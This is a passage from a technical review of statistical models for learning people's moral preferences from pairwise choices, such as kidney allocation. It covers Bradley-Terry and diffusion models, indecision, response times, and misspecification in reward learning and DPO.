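The Bradley-Terry model can represent any rule that scores each patient without reference to the other, but not a rule that ignores small differences between them. One participant looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years. Patient X would gain 20 years and has no dependents, Y would gain 17 and has one, and Z would gain 14 and has two. The participant would choose Y over X and Z over Y, because the years are close in both pairs and the chosen patient has more dependents. But they would choose X over Z, because six years is not close, and no set of utilities can reproduce this cycle.

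It is less clear whether one scale can describe the choices of someone who counts points. One participant gave one patient three points, for having more dependents, more years to gain and a normal weight, and gave the other patient two, for working hours and waiting time. Counting the features on which each patient is ahead can produce cycles, as an earlier example showed. If every feature had only two values, being ahead would mean having the better value. The difference in points would then equal the difference between two fixed totals, and the Bradley-Terry model would fit. But most features in the kidney survey have more than two values.

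The choices of the participant who gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar are harder to describe with one scale. A regression with a term for that similarity could predict the choices well, but it would no longer assign each patient a utility.

Some participants also worked out their strategy as they went. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A researcher could fit separate weights before and after such a change, but would need to know when it happened and have enough answers on each side.

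The interviews are better evidence that these rules exist than that they decide many choices. Three comparisons are too few to confirm that someone follows the rule they describe. When the interviewers showed participants five strategies, many said that weighing and adding features was closest to their own, although they could give only relative weights. Weighted sums also predict nearly nine in ten choices in the kidney survey. Rules that don't fit the model may therefore matter mainly for contested pairs, or people may describe their decisions as more rule-bound than they are.

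### Do moral choices form an order?

Cycles in a person's answers don't prove that they lack a consistent order. Suppose someone follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with gaps of 1 between Patients A and B and between B and C. If they compare each of the three pairs once, noise alone will produce a cycle about 13% of the time. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, therefore objected to an index of intransitivity that was not based on a model of choice. They reanalysed the same data with two established models of variable but transitive preference.

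Regenwetter and colleagues applied this approach to the moral choices of 28 people in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, adapted the design to test AI systems. In their version, the options are violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty, and each question asks which of two violations is worse. Regenwetter and colleagues tested three hypotheses about each person:

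- The weak utility model: the person has one fixed order, and on every pair follows it at least half the time.
- A stricter version: the person has one fixed order and rarely departs from it. Wasson and colleagues' equivalent requires at least 90% agreement on every pair.
- The random utility hypothesis: the person's utilities fluctuate, so each answer comes from an order that is transitive but may differ from the previous one.

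All 28 people's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility hypothesis. The stricter version performed poorly, and a Bayesian comparison favoured the random utility hypothesis. On that account, a person's ranking is itself uncertain, rather than one fixed ranking that they sometimes misapply.

Neither of the two successful hypotheses implies the other. Suppose someone is equally likely to be in any of three moods, and ranks three violations from worst to least bad as XYZ in the first mood, YZX in the second and ZXY in the third. Two thirds of the time they call X worse than Y, and they call Y worse than Z and Z worse than X equally often. Every answer comes from a transitive order, but the weak utility model fails because no single order agrees with the majority of answers on all three pairs.

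Wasson and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure. Someone who always calls X worse than Y and Y worse than Z, but calls X worse than Z only half the time, satisfies the weak utility model. These choices violate the random utility hypothesis, however, because every order that puts X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both hypotheses but is more specific. If X beats Y with probability 0.6 and Y beats Z with probability 0.6, both hypotheses allow any probability from 0.5 to 1 for X over Z, while the Bradley-Terry model allows only 0.692. Passing the test therefore rules out some objections to a single scale, but it does not show that utility gaps add up or that the noise is the same size for every pair.

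The test is still demanding in principle. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided which principle was ahead in each pair, the results would form a consistent order only about once in 416 attempts. In practice, a violation can go unnoticed when the number of answers is limited. Someone with a 40% probability of choosing X over Z would still choose X in at least five of ten showings 37% of the time.

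Pooling different scenarios about the same principles could hide violations too. For example, X might always beat Y, Y always beat Z and Z always beat X in one set of scenarios, while all three results are reversed in another. Averaging the two sets gives probabilities of one half, which satisfy both hypotheses even though each set is a cycle. Wasson and colleagues found a similar effect in five language models. Only 13 of 60 separate sets of choices satisfied the random utility hypothesis, but after averaging, the choices of four of the five models did. They cite the human study as an example of research that aggregates responses in this way. Averaged data therefore can't settle whether the order found in people's choices was an artefact.

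The test also provides little evidence about rules like the one that made X, Y and Z cycle in the kidney example. That rule applies only to options with several graded features, such as years gained and number of dependents, and violations of the seven principles don't vary in that way. The same 28 people could rank the principles consistently and still choose inconsistently between patients.

How a person ranks acts may also depend on the kind of question. If each act had one number, people should rank two acts the same way whether they judged them separately or side by side. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can fully reverse from one task to another. Someone's paired comparisons could therefore be perfectly transitive and still give a different order from their judgements of each act alone.

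### What does a forced choice hide?

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities, each of which carries authority for them. They add up the evidence for Patient A and the evidence for Patient B separately. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two totals, but Flanigan and Si also use the sum. If the sum is very small, the person is indifferent. If the sum is large but the difference is a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, they have a clear preference.

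Participant 16's choices can be used to test this. This participant gives 0.1 points per year gained, 0.5 per dependent and 0.2 per year waited. The first row below is the running example. In the second, the patients are identical except that A would gain one more year.

| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Gap | Bradley-Terry probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
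| One extra year for A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

Suppose the participant needs the difference to be at least a quarter of the sum. In the running example, the difference is only about 5% of the sum, so they are in conflict. In the second pair it is 100%, so they either clearly prefer A or consider one year too little to matter. The Bradley-Terry model treats the two pairs identically, although few people would find them equally hard.

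But even when the choice is forced, a researcher who has estimated the weights correctly can calculate the competing values, 1.0 and 0.9. The researcher can't recover how one-sided the evidence must be before the participant considers the question settled. Flanigan and Si prove that nothing is lost if that threshold is zero, the threshold for indifference is also zero, and each priority can judge a case without reference to other cases. Bradley-Terry is then a special case of their model.

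The weights can be wrong if people switch to another rule when they are torn. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Flanigan and Si simulated people who did something similar, along with people who chose at random and people who favoured whichever candidate resembled them. When they fitted a standard Bradley-Terry model to each, the errors in the weights ranged from 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6% of the utility at stake on average, but the worst decisions lost between 17% and 39%.

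To show that such conflict is common, Flanigan and Si searched the interview transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction and statements that the choice was hard. They found at least one such sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. This criterion is easy to meet, since most people hedge when they think aloud. Only eight participants showed such signs on two or more of the three pairs.

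Their second argument concerns priorities that apply to a whole policy. Suppose someone must recommend how to divide two food parcels between two people, one of whom is a relative. This person gives equality 90% of the weight and family 10%. If asked only who should get the first parcel, the person can't apply equality, because the answer depends on who gets the second. If they consider both possibilities equally, equality supports both recipients equally and cancels out. Only family affects the answer, so a model fitted to such answers gives both parcels to the relative. That policy scores 0.10 by the person's own values, whereas giving each recipient one parcel scores 0.95.

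No amount of data from questions about single parcels can correct this error. Asking the person to compare complete policies could, because they would choose giving each recipient one parcel over giving both to the relative. The argument is therefore an objection to asking about cases in isolation. It doesn't show that the person lacks a single scale for policies, and Flanigan and Si score policies with a weighted sum.

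### Indifference, incomparability and refusal

A person who can't choose between two patients may be indifferent, meaning they consider the two equally deserving. They may instead think that neither patient has the better claim and that the claims aren't equal either. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* allows for options to be unranked in this way. The person may also refuse to trade, because they believe that extra years for one person can never make up for passing over another.

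Changing the pair can separate these attitudes. The table shows what each person would do if Patient A's expected gain increased.

| Attitude | Original pair | A gains 1 more year | A gains 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No preference | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| Incomparability | No preference | Still no preference | May choose A |
| Refusal to trade | No preference | Still no preference | Still no preference |

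If all three people answer at random when they have no preference, each is equally likely to choose either of the original patients in a forced choice. The Bradley-Terry model then assigns the two patients equal utility. For the person who refuses to trade, the model would also have to treat 20 extra years as worthless, even if that person always chooses the patient who would live longer when nothing else differs.

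Someone who gives age strict priority refuses to trade it off against anything else. They will choose the younger patient every time, so their forced choices will split close to 100-0. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found this pattern in two language models, which chose the younger patient whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. The human participants sometimes favoured an older patient over a young, heavy-drinking one in poor health.

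People without a settled preference don't always answer at random. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin".

| Group | Choices of the more popular patient | Choices of the other patient | Coin flips |
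|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not offered |
| Allowed to flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If coin flips represented random choices, splitting them equally between the two patients would give the more popular patient 77% of the second group's answers. The group that had to choose picked that patient 83% of the time. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose.

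Even a very small difference between two people can produce near-unanimous choices. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to pick one, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The Bradley-Terry model would infer a large utility gap from the forced answers, although participants may have used the extra drink only because they needed some reason to choose.

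### What would a third answer add?

Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties since the 1960s. In one of McElfresh and colleagues' versions, choosing A has a score equal to the utility gap, choosing B has the negative of that score, and flipping a coin has a fixed score λ. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. With λ = 1, someone would flip a coin 57% of the time at a gap of 0.1 and 27% of the time at a gap of 2.

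This version treats a coin flip as a sign that the patients are close. To test other explanations, McElfresh and colleagues gave a new group 40 random pairs each and fitted separate models to the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once. The closeness rule predicted best for 29 of them. A rule that people flip when both patients have strong claims was best for 22, and a neural network was best for 30. A rule that people flip unless one patient is better on every feature was best for nobody. These counts are rough because each model was fitted to only 20 answers, but they suggest that people don't all mean the same thing by a coin flip.

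Dickerson and colleagues report another result that conflict between features cannot easily explain. People chose the coin-flip answer about equally often on each of 14 kidney questions, even though nine of the pairs differed in only one feature and so involved no trade-off between features. Some participants may have thought that the feature shouldn't count, or that they shouldn't be the one to decide.

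Even an ambiguous third answer can help to estimate someone's weights. Suppose participant 16 reports conflict over the running example, and the researcher already knows the weights for dependents and waiting time, which put the evidence for B at 0.9. With the threshold of a quarter, the evidence for A must be between 0.54 and 1.5, so each year of life gained is worth between 0.054 and 0.15 points. If the participant had been forced to choose and had picked A, the researcher could infer only that a year is probably worth more than 0.09 points.

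Flanigan and Si found large gains of this kind in simulations. With moderately high thresholds, 100 questions that allowed indecision reduced the total error in the weights to 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions. Asking the simulated people to distinguish conflict from indifference had almost no effect on the speed of learning. However, they reported their indecision accurately, and the software chose the most informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real participants might use the third answer to avoid the effort of deciding.

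A participant may also choose a coin flip because they think it is the fair way to allocate the kidney. Recording that choice as missing data would discard the judgement, and recording it as a tie would misstate the reason for it. When a good can be divided, people can show directly how they balance competing values. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) asked people how many civilians should be sacrificed in a series of war dilemmas. People often gave compromise answers, and their judgements respected the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. A single kidney cannot be divided, so a participant who wants to honour both patients' claims can do so only by asking for a lottery.

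## What can response times reveal about values that choices cannot?

A forced choice shows which patient a person picked, but not how strongly they favoured that patient. Repeating the choice helps measure this only if they sometimes pick the other patient. If a participant chooses Patient A all twenty times, the utility gap could be 4, 8 or 40. Response times can help because people usually answer faster when they clearly prefer one option, and a survey can record them without asking anything extra. Almost all the evidence that this works comes from simulations and from choices about money and food. The closest evidence to a moral choice comes from a game in which people divide money with a stranger.

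### Strength relative to caution

In the basic diffusion model, the formulas for choice probability and mean decision time have a factor in common. If P is the probability of choosing Patient A, then 2P − 1 equals tanh(av/s²), and the mean decision time is a/v times the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

(2P − 1) / mean decision time = v/a

The evidence averages a(2P − 1) at the moment of choice. This average comes entirely from the drift, which adds v units per second, so v/a equals 2P − 1 divided by the mean decision time. In the running example, P is 0.881 and the mean decision time is 3.05 seconds, so v/a is 0.762/3.05 = 0.25 per second. On average, the drift covers a quarter of the distance from the starting point to the boundary each second.

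Choices alone give only the product of the strength of a person's preference (the drift, v) and their caution (the boundary, a), because the log-odds are 2av when s = 1. Adding response times also gives the ratio v/a, the strength of the preference relative to caution, so a researcher can separate v from a. When participant 14 doubled the boundary, the log-odds for a gap of 1 rose from 1 to 2, but v/a fell from 0.125 to 0.0625. Multiplying half the log-odds by v/a gives v², which is 0.0625 in both cases, so the drift stayed at 0.25.

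The calculation also works for people who almost never waver. Participant 14 has a 70% chance of choosing A in all twenty showings at a gap of 4, and a 99% chance at a gap of 8, so the twenty choices will probably be the same at both gaps. But the mean decision times are 1.9 and 1.0 seconds, and over twenty showings that difference is about three times its standard error.

When the boundary is known, the choice in a single answer provides 4a²P(1 − P) of statistical information about the drift. The choice and time together provide information equal to the mean decision time.

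| Utility gap | Information from choice | Information from choice and time | Untimed answers worth one timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 3.05 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.93 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 1.00 | about 190 |

Response times add a great deal to what choices reveal about a person's values when the choice is easy, but almost nothing when the patients are nearly tied. This may be part of the reason the drift-diffusion model predicted held-out kidney choices no better than logistic regression. Predicting an easy choice only requires identifying the preferred patient, so a better estimate of how strongly the person prefers that patient doesn't improve accuracy.

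### Reading time hides strong preferences

The identity requires decision times, but a survey records response times, which also include reading time. If a researcher forgets to subtract participant 14's 3 seconds of reading, the decision time used in the identity will be 3 seconds too long.

| Utility gap | True v/a | Estimate with reading time left in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.126 |
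| 4 | 0.5 | 0.196 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.250 |

Gaps of 4 and 1 now appear to differ in strength by about 2.8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and gaps of 8 and 1 by only 3.6 to 1. The estimate can't exceed one third, however strong the preference, because no response takes less than 3 seconds. Subtracting too much causes the opposite error, so if the researcher subtracts 4 seconds, the 4-to-1 ratio appears as about 6 to 1.

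If reading time varies from pair to pair, it may change the order in which pairs rank by strength of preference, which a constant error would not do. For example, if an unusual medical history takes two extra seconds to read, people's preferences about it will look weaker than they are.

### Ranking people who chose alike

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) tested whether response times can distinguish people who make the same choices. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50, and 44 declined. The researchers then estimated each person's loss aversion from all 30 of their choices. Among the 44, those who took longer to decline the first gamble tended to be less loss-averse (rank correlation 0.43), so a single response time helped distinguish people who had given the same answer.

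The data closest to moral choice came from 30 people who repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous stranger. Konovalov and Krajbich used all the choices to estimate how much each person disliked being better off than the stranger. They then took six questions that most people answered the same way, and looked only at the 20 people who had given the popular answer. The ranking of these 20 by median response time closely matched their ranking from the full set of choices (correlation 0.84). For people's dislike of being *worse* off than the stranger, the correlation was 0.50 among 26 people. Both figures are rough because the groups are small, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

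A researcher who ranks people by speed has to assume that differences in caution and reading speed don't outweigh the differences in preference. Random differences in caution would only make the ranking noisier, but differences related to values would bias it. Baron and Gürçay found that people with a stronger utilitarian tendency took longer to give both kinds of answer to moral dilemmas. Ranking by speed would therefore make their utilitarian preferences look weaker than they are.

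Konovalov and Krajbich also tried to estimate preferences without using the choices. Their most successful method took the slowest tenth of each person's answers, calculated the preference that would make the options in each of those questions equally attractive, and averaged the results. These estimates correlated with the choice-based ones at 0.44 to 0.71, depending on the task. A diffusion model with the same boundary for everyone gave somewhat lower correlations, from 0.36 to 0.57. Giving each person their own boundary and non-decision time helped in most tasks, but the correlation for dislike of being worse off, which was measured with 48 choices per person, fell to 0.09. In the task about delayed payments, the researchers also had to drop 16 of 39 people because their estimates reached the limits of the allowed range.

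### Which choices will people reverse?

In two of the tasks, people faced every question twice. Choices between money now and more money later took a median of 1.36 seconds if the person later reversed them and 1.17 seconds if they repeated them. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. Konovalov and Krajbich found that slow choices were still more likely to be reversed after controlling for the estimated utility gap between the options.

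If the gap is known exactly, the basic diffusion model doesn't predict that slower choices are more likely to be reversed, because the choice and its time are then independent. In practice, a researcher is unsure of the gap, and a slow answer is evidence that it is small. Suppose participant 14's gap for some pair is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and they choose the patient favoured by the larger gap. If the decision took 1 second, the odds are about 4.5 to 1 that the gap is 4, and there is an 11% chance that they will reverse their choice next time. If it took 6 seconds, the odds are nearly 3 to 1 that the gap is 0, and the chance of a reversal is 37%. Drift that varies between showings would have a similar effect only if some of the variation persisted from one showing to the next.

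The repeated pairs in Keswani and colleagues' kidney data would allow the same test on moral choices. The main obstacle is that kidney questions take longer to answer than the questions in Konovalov and Krajbich's study, which usually took participants 1 to 3 seconds. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that their results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, in which a long pause might reflect careful reasoning.

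### Estimating utilities without a formula

Most models of the kidney task assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, which is wrong for anyone who discounts later years of life or uses thresholds. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each option its own utility and estimates them all from choice shares and mean response times.

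The method takes microseconds to run and starts with the observed log-odds for every pair. Under the model, the log-odds for A over B should equal the log-odds for A over C plus those for C over B, but because of sampling error they never quite do. Suppose the log-odds are 2.0 for A over B, 0.5 for A over C and 0.9 for C over B. The indirect estimate for A over B, through C, is then 1.4. With three options, the method gives the direct estimate of 2.0 twice the weight of the indirect one, which results in 1.8. After adjusting every pair this way, the researcher calculates the boundary from the mean response times and divides the adjusted log-odds by twice the boundary to get the drifts.

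Berlinghieri and colleagues tested this on data from two existing experiments about rewards. In the first, 20 people learned how often each of six Japanese characters paid out, then chose between every pair eight times in each of two sessions. In the second, 70 people chose between grids of coloured squares that were worth different amounts. On average, the estimated utilities rose in a straight line with the probability of a payout in the first experiment, and slightly more than proportionally with the value of the squares in the second. The researchers had not built either shape into the method. Individuals' estimates were significantly closer to a straight line than those from logistic regression in the second experiment, but not in the first. People chose between two highly valued options faster than the model predicted.

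Neither task was moral, and both had an objective payoff for checking the utilities, which moral choices lack. The method also needs repeated pairs, with answers that vary for some of them, whereas most kidney pairs appeared only once. A suitable experiment might use eight patients, which make 28 pairs, and show each pair ten times. One participant could answer those 280 questions, but many of the pairs would be easy, and participants would soon start to recognise them. The results would also mean little for someone whose utility gaps aren't additive, such as a person who ignores small differences in years gained.

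### What if the diffusion model is wrong?

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that response times can reveal which option someone prefers without a diffusion model or any assumption about the shape of the noise. Choices alone can't do this. Suppose participant 14 feels a gap of 1 in favour of Patient A on 60% of occasions and a gap of 4 in favour of Patient B on the other 40%. They choose A more often, but the average gap is 1 in favour of B.

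Their condition concerns the whole distribution of response times. Suppose a person answers faster when the felt gap between A and B is larger, whichever they favour. If, by every point in time, they are at least as likely to have chosen A as B, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's. Each point in time corresponds to some size of felt gap, so the condition means that gaps of at least that size favour A at least as often as B. If this is true for every size, the average gap cannot favour B. In the example, most answers favour A but the quickest all favour B, so the condition holds for neither patient and the researcher cannot draw a conclusion.

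If the noise is also symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the person never compared directly. Under a stricter assumption, response times can predict the choice probabilities for new pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that data from standard diffusion and noisy utility models always meet the basic condition.

These theorems apply to moral choices if their assumptions do. The difficult assumption is that stronger feelings produce faster answers. Someone who feels strongly about dependents might take more care, and so answer more slowly, whenever a patient has one. However, in the kidney survey, people's unusual answers were slower than their usual ones, as we would expect if the usual answer reflects the preference. This result comes from pooled data, and nobody has checked the assumption for individual participants.

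### Using times to train reward models

Developers of AI systems rarely collect enough answers about one pair to calculate P and a mean time for it, so they need a model that generalises across pairs. Sawarni and colleagues code each choice as +1 or −1 and set the boundary to 1. The identity then implies that the average choice equals the utility gap times the mean decision time. If developers take the obvious approach of training one model to predict the times and then finding utilities that make this product match the choices, any error in the predicted times distorts the utilities.

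Sawarni and colleagues address this by adjusting each choice before fitting the utilities. They subtract from it the difference between the actual and predicted times, multiplied by a rough first estimate of the gap. If the predicted time is slightly too long, the adjustment almost exactly offsets the error. For utilities that are weighted sums, they prove that with enough data this method estimates the weights more precisely than using choices alone. The advantage grows exponentially with the size of the gaps, much as we would expect from the information table above.

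All the response times came from a simulated diffusion process, even in an experiment with real images, where an existing scoring model supplied the utilities. None of the choices involved moral questions. In one set of simulations with a boundary of 1.5, the mean squared error in the utilities was 18.4 with choices alone, 12.3 with the obvious approach and 9.8 with the adjustment. Across the same three methods, the utility lost by picking the wrong option fell from 0.381 to 0.315 to 0.312, so nearly all the benefit for making decisions came from using response times rather than from the adjustment.

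Sawarni and colleagues also state that a small mistake about non-decision time has only a second-order effect, meaning halving the mistake would cut the resulting error to a quarter or less. This doesn't follow from their method. If d seconds of reading remain in the recorded times, the model will learn to predict those seconds too, and the adjustment will average zero. The estimated gap is then the true gap multiplied by t/(t + d), where t is the mean decision time. At a gap of 4 in the running example, leaving in half a second shrinks the estimate by 21%, and a quarter of a second shrinks it by 11%. Halving the mistake therefore roughly halves the error, so anyone applying the method to moral questions would need an accurate measure of reading time.

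*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids part of this problem by using only the order of the times. The method sorts one person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger utility gaps. Adding 3 seconds to every time doesn't change the result, and a generally slow person's times are compared only with each other. With a single comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. On simulated data, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry to reach the same accuracy.

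Ranking comparisons by real response times performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues tried it on a data set in which 227 crowdworkers had compared AI-written answers. Ranking them by how much the workers agreed did gain 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry on a separate benchmark. The response times probably did not help because they included the time spent rating the answers on several scales and writing justifications. A moral survey that stopped timing once the respondent had chosen might do better, provided that all its questions took about equally long to read.

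Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, wanted a model that could predict a new person's choices from a handful of examples, without retraining. They prove that a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, cannot do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can do it from choices and response times together. Ordinary logistic regression can learn a new person's weights from enough choices if the Bradley-Terry model is right, so the proof does not establish a general limit on what choices can reveal.

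The real data came from 42 people choosing between gambles on which food they would get. Given 16 examples from people who weren't in the training data, a small language model predicted 63.1% of choices without response times and 70.5% with them. For people like those in the training data, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.0%. In simulations, response times helped with unfamiliar people but reduced accuracy for familiar ones, from 93.6% to 87.8% with the simplified model. The theory also averages the times of several people with identical preferences. Moral views differ so much between people that such groups would be hard to find, and one person's times would be much noisier than the average.

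### When each person answers only once

Pooling choices from several people creates a problem that more choices can't solve. Suppose four people compare Patients A and B. One has a gap of +4 in favour of A, and the other three have gaps of −1. The mean gap is +0.25, so A is ahead on average. But the first person chooses A with probability 0.982 and the others with probability 0.269, so the pooled share for A is only 0.45. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would rank B above A, however many choices were collected. The strong preference has too little influence because a choice probability can't exceed 1.

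Whether B is the wrong answer depends on the aim. B would win a vote three to one, and many people think moral disagreements should be settled by vote. Echenique and colleagues explicitly aim for average utility, a utilitarian standard that gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones.

If a researcher knew who gave each answer and had enough answers from each person, they could apply the identity to the four people separately. The values of v/a would be 0.5 for one person and −0.125 for each of the other three. Their average is +0.03, which correctly favours A. Dividing the pooled 2P − 1 by the pooled mean time would still favour B, because the pooled 2P − 1 is negative. Echenique and colleagues solve the harder problem in which every answer comes from a different, anonymous person. They derive a weight for each answer from its decision time and the boundary. If choices of A count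 as positive and choices of B as negative, the weighted answers average out to the mean drift, whatever the mix of people.

With a boundary of 2, a decision that takes half a second has a weight of 3.5. The weight falls to 1.5 at one second, 0.5 at two seconds and 0.08 at four. The one person who strongly favours A usually decides quickly, and so gets more influence. Unfortunately, accidental clicks are also usually quick, and one made after half a second counts as much as seven decisions that took two seconds.

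Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They removed the names, estimated the average weights for money and delay, and compared these with the average of weights fitted to each person separately. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same ratio. Their method reached about 0.998, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so the improvement was consistent but small. Because the individually fitted weights also came from choices, the comparison could not show whether response times had captured each person's strength of preference correctly.

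For moral choices, the method would be most useful on websites like the Moral Machine, where each visitor answers only a few questions. But it assumes everyone has the same boundary, which is doubtful when some visitors are hurrying. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries differ, their estimate of the shared boundary approaches the lowest one in the population, so a few careless visitors could determine how everyone's answers are weighted. They can correct for reading time if it is the same for everyone, but they leave varying reading times to future work. Reading times would vary a good deal in scenarios with up to ten characters.

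## What goes wrong when values are learned with a choice model that does not fit?

Someone who ignores small differences between patients, or who changes their mind halfway through a survey, doesn't choose in the way either standard model assumes. Statisticians call this mismatch misspecification. Fitting either model to the person's answers will still produce a set of weights. How much harm the mismatch does depends on which questions the person answered and how the weights are later used.

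### What does a bad fit converge to?

When a person follows the Bradley-Terry model, more answers bring the fitted weights closer to the true ones. When they don't, more answers bring the weights closer to something else, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies. Let p be the person's true probability of choosing the first option in some pair, and q the probability the model gives. The mismatch for that pair is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

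p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The mismatch is zero when q equals p and grows as they differ more. With unlimited data, the fit minimises the average mismatch over all the pairs, weighted by how often the researcher asks about each pair.

Suppose participant 17 gives a patient one point for having any dependents, however many. Three patients who differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 dependents are then worth 0, 1 and 1. The noise is exactly what the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but the researcher wrongly assumes that every dependent adds the same number of points, w. If the survey asks about the three pairs equally often, the best w satisfies

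2S(w) + 2S(2w) = 0.731 + 2 × 0.731 + 0.5

where S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). On the right are the participant's probabilities of choosing the patient with more dependents, each multiplied by the difference in dependents. On the left is the same total according to the model. The solution is w = 0.49.

| Pairs in the survey | Fitted points per dependent | P(1 over 0) | P(2 over 0) | P(2 over 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
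| Participant 17's true probabilities | – | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| All three, equally often | 0.49 | 0.620 | 0.727 | 0.620 |
| Only 0 against 1 | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Only 1 against 2 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The same person can therefore seem to give each dependent a full point, half a point or nothing. In the first two fits, the model assigns a higher value to two dependents than to one, although the participant is indifferent. Collecting 30,000 answers instead of 300 would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the 0.49 from about 0.09 to 0.009, but this would only make the researcher more confident in an estimate that does not match anyone's values.

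Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Any positive weight predicts the participant's more likely answer in the first two pairs, and no model can beat 50% in the third, so the bad fit reaches the highest possible accuracy, about 65%. The fit will be closest on the kinds of pairs participants were asked about, so these should be the kinds that the model will later have to judge.

The same weighting appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the language model can't represent the true rewards, the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Training can then reverse a preference or lower the model's average reward.

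Giving each patient a separate utility would fix participant 17's fit, but not every misfit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. In one version of the example, a person chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The person chooses the better option most of the time in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks B first, with scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's lopsided wins over C raise its score by more than its narrow losses to A lower it. Without the comparisons between A and C, the scores would have been 2.4, 2.0 and 0, which is the right order.

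Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. In this account, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in value and the attention the person gives to it. A 60–40 split can mean that two options are close in value, or that they are far apart but the difference is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry model always treats them as close. Choices alone can't separate value, attention and default tendencies. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better.

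As evidence, Xing reports cycles larger than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. But those votes come from many people, and disagreement between voters can create cycles even if every voter is attentive and consistent.

### Choosing a patient can lower that patient's score

Suppose the model fitted to participant 17's answers currently adds one point to a patient's score for each dependent. The participant then chooses a patient with one dependent over an otherwise identical patient with two. A linear model can make this answer more probable only by lowering the weight on dependents, perhaps to 0.9. The chosen patient's score then falls from 1 to 0.9, while a patient with no dependents stays at 0. Choosing a patient has therefore reduced that patient's lead over a third patient who wasn't in the question.

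*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of this form to show that even a simple model can have this fault. A method is monotone if favouring an option in a comparison never lowers that option's score. The Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each option is monotone, but it can't score an option that nobody has compared. Fageot and colleagues prove that some feature-based models are also monotone. In the simplest, the options fall into non-overlapping groups, and each option's score is its group's score plus an individual adjustment. Grouping patients by number of dependents would work for participant 17. A weighted sum of five numerical features is not guaranteed to be monotone.

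If a participant values each additional dependent equally, choosing the patient with fewer is evidence that dependents count for less, and the score should fall. For participant 17, lowering the score is a mistake because the assumption of equal steps is false. Fageot and colleagues also worry that people may start to answer tactically if they notice that honest answers hurt the options they favour.

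### Which errors matter for which uses?

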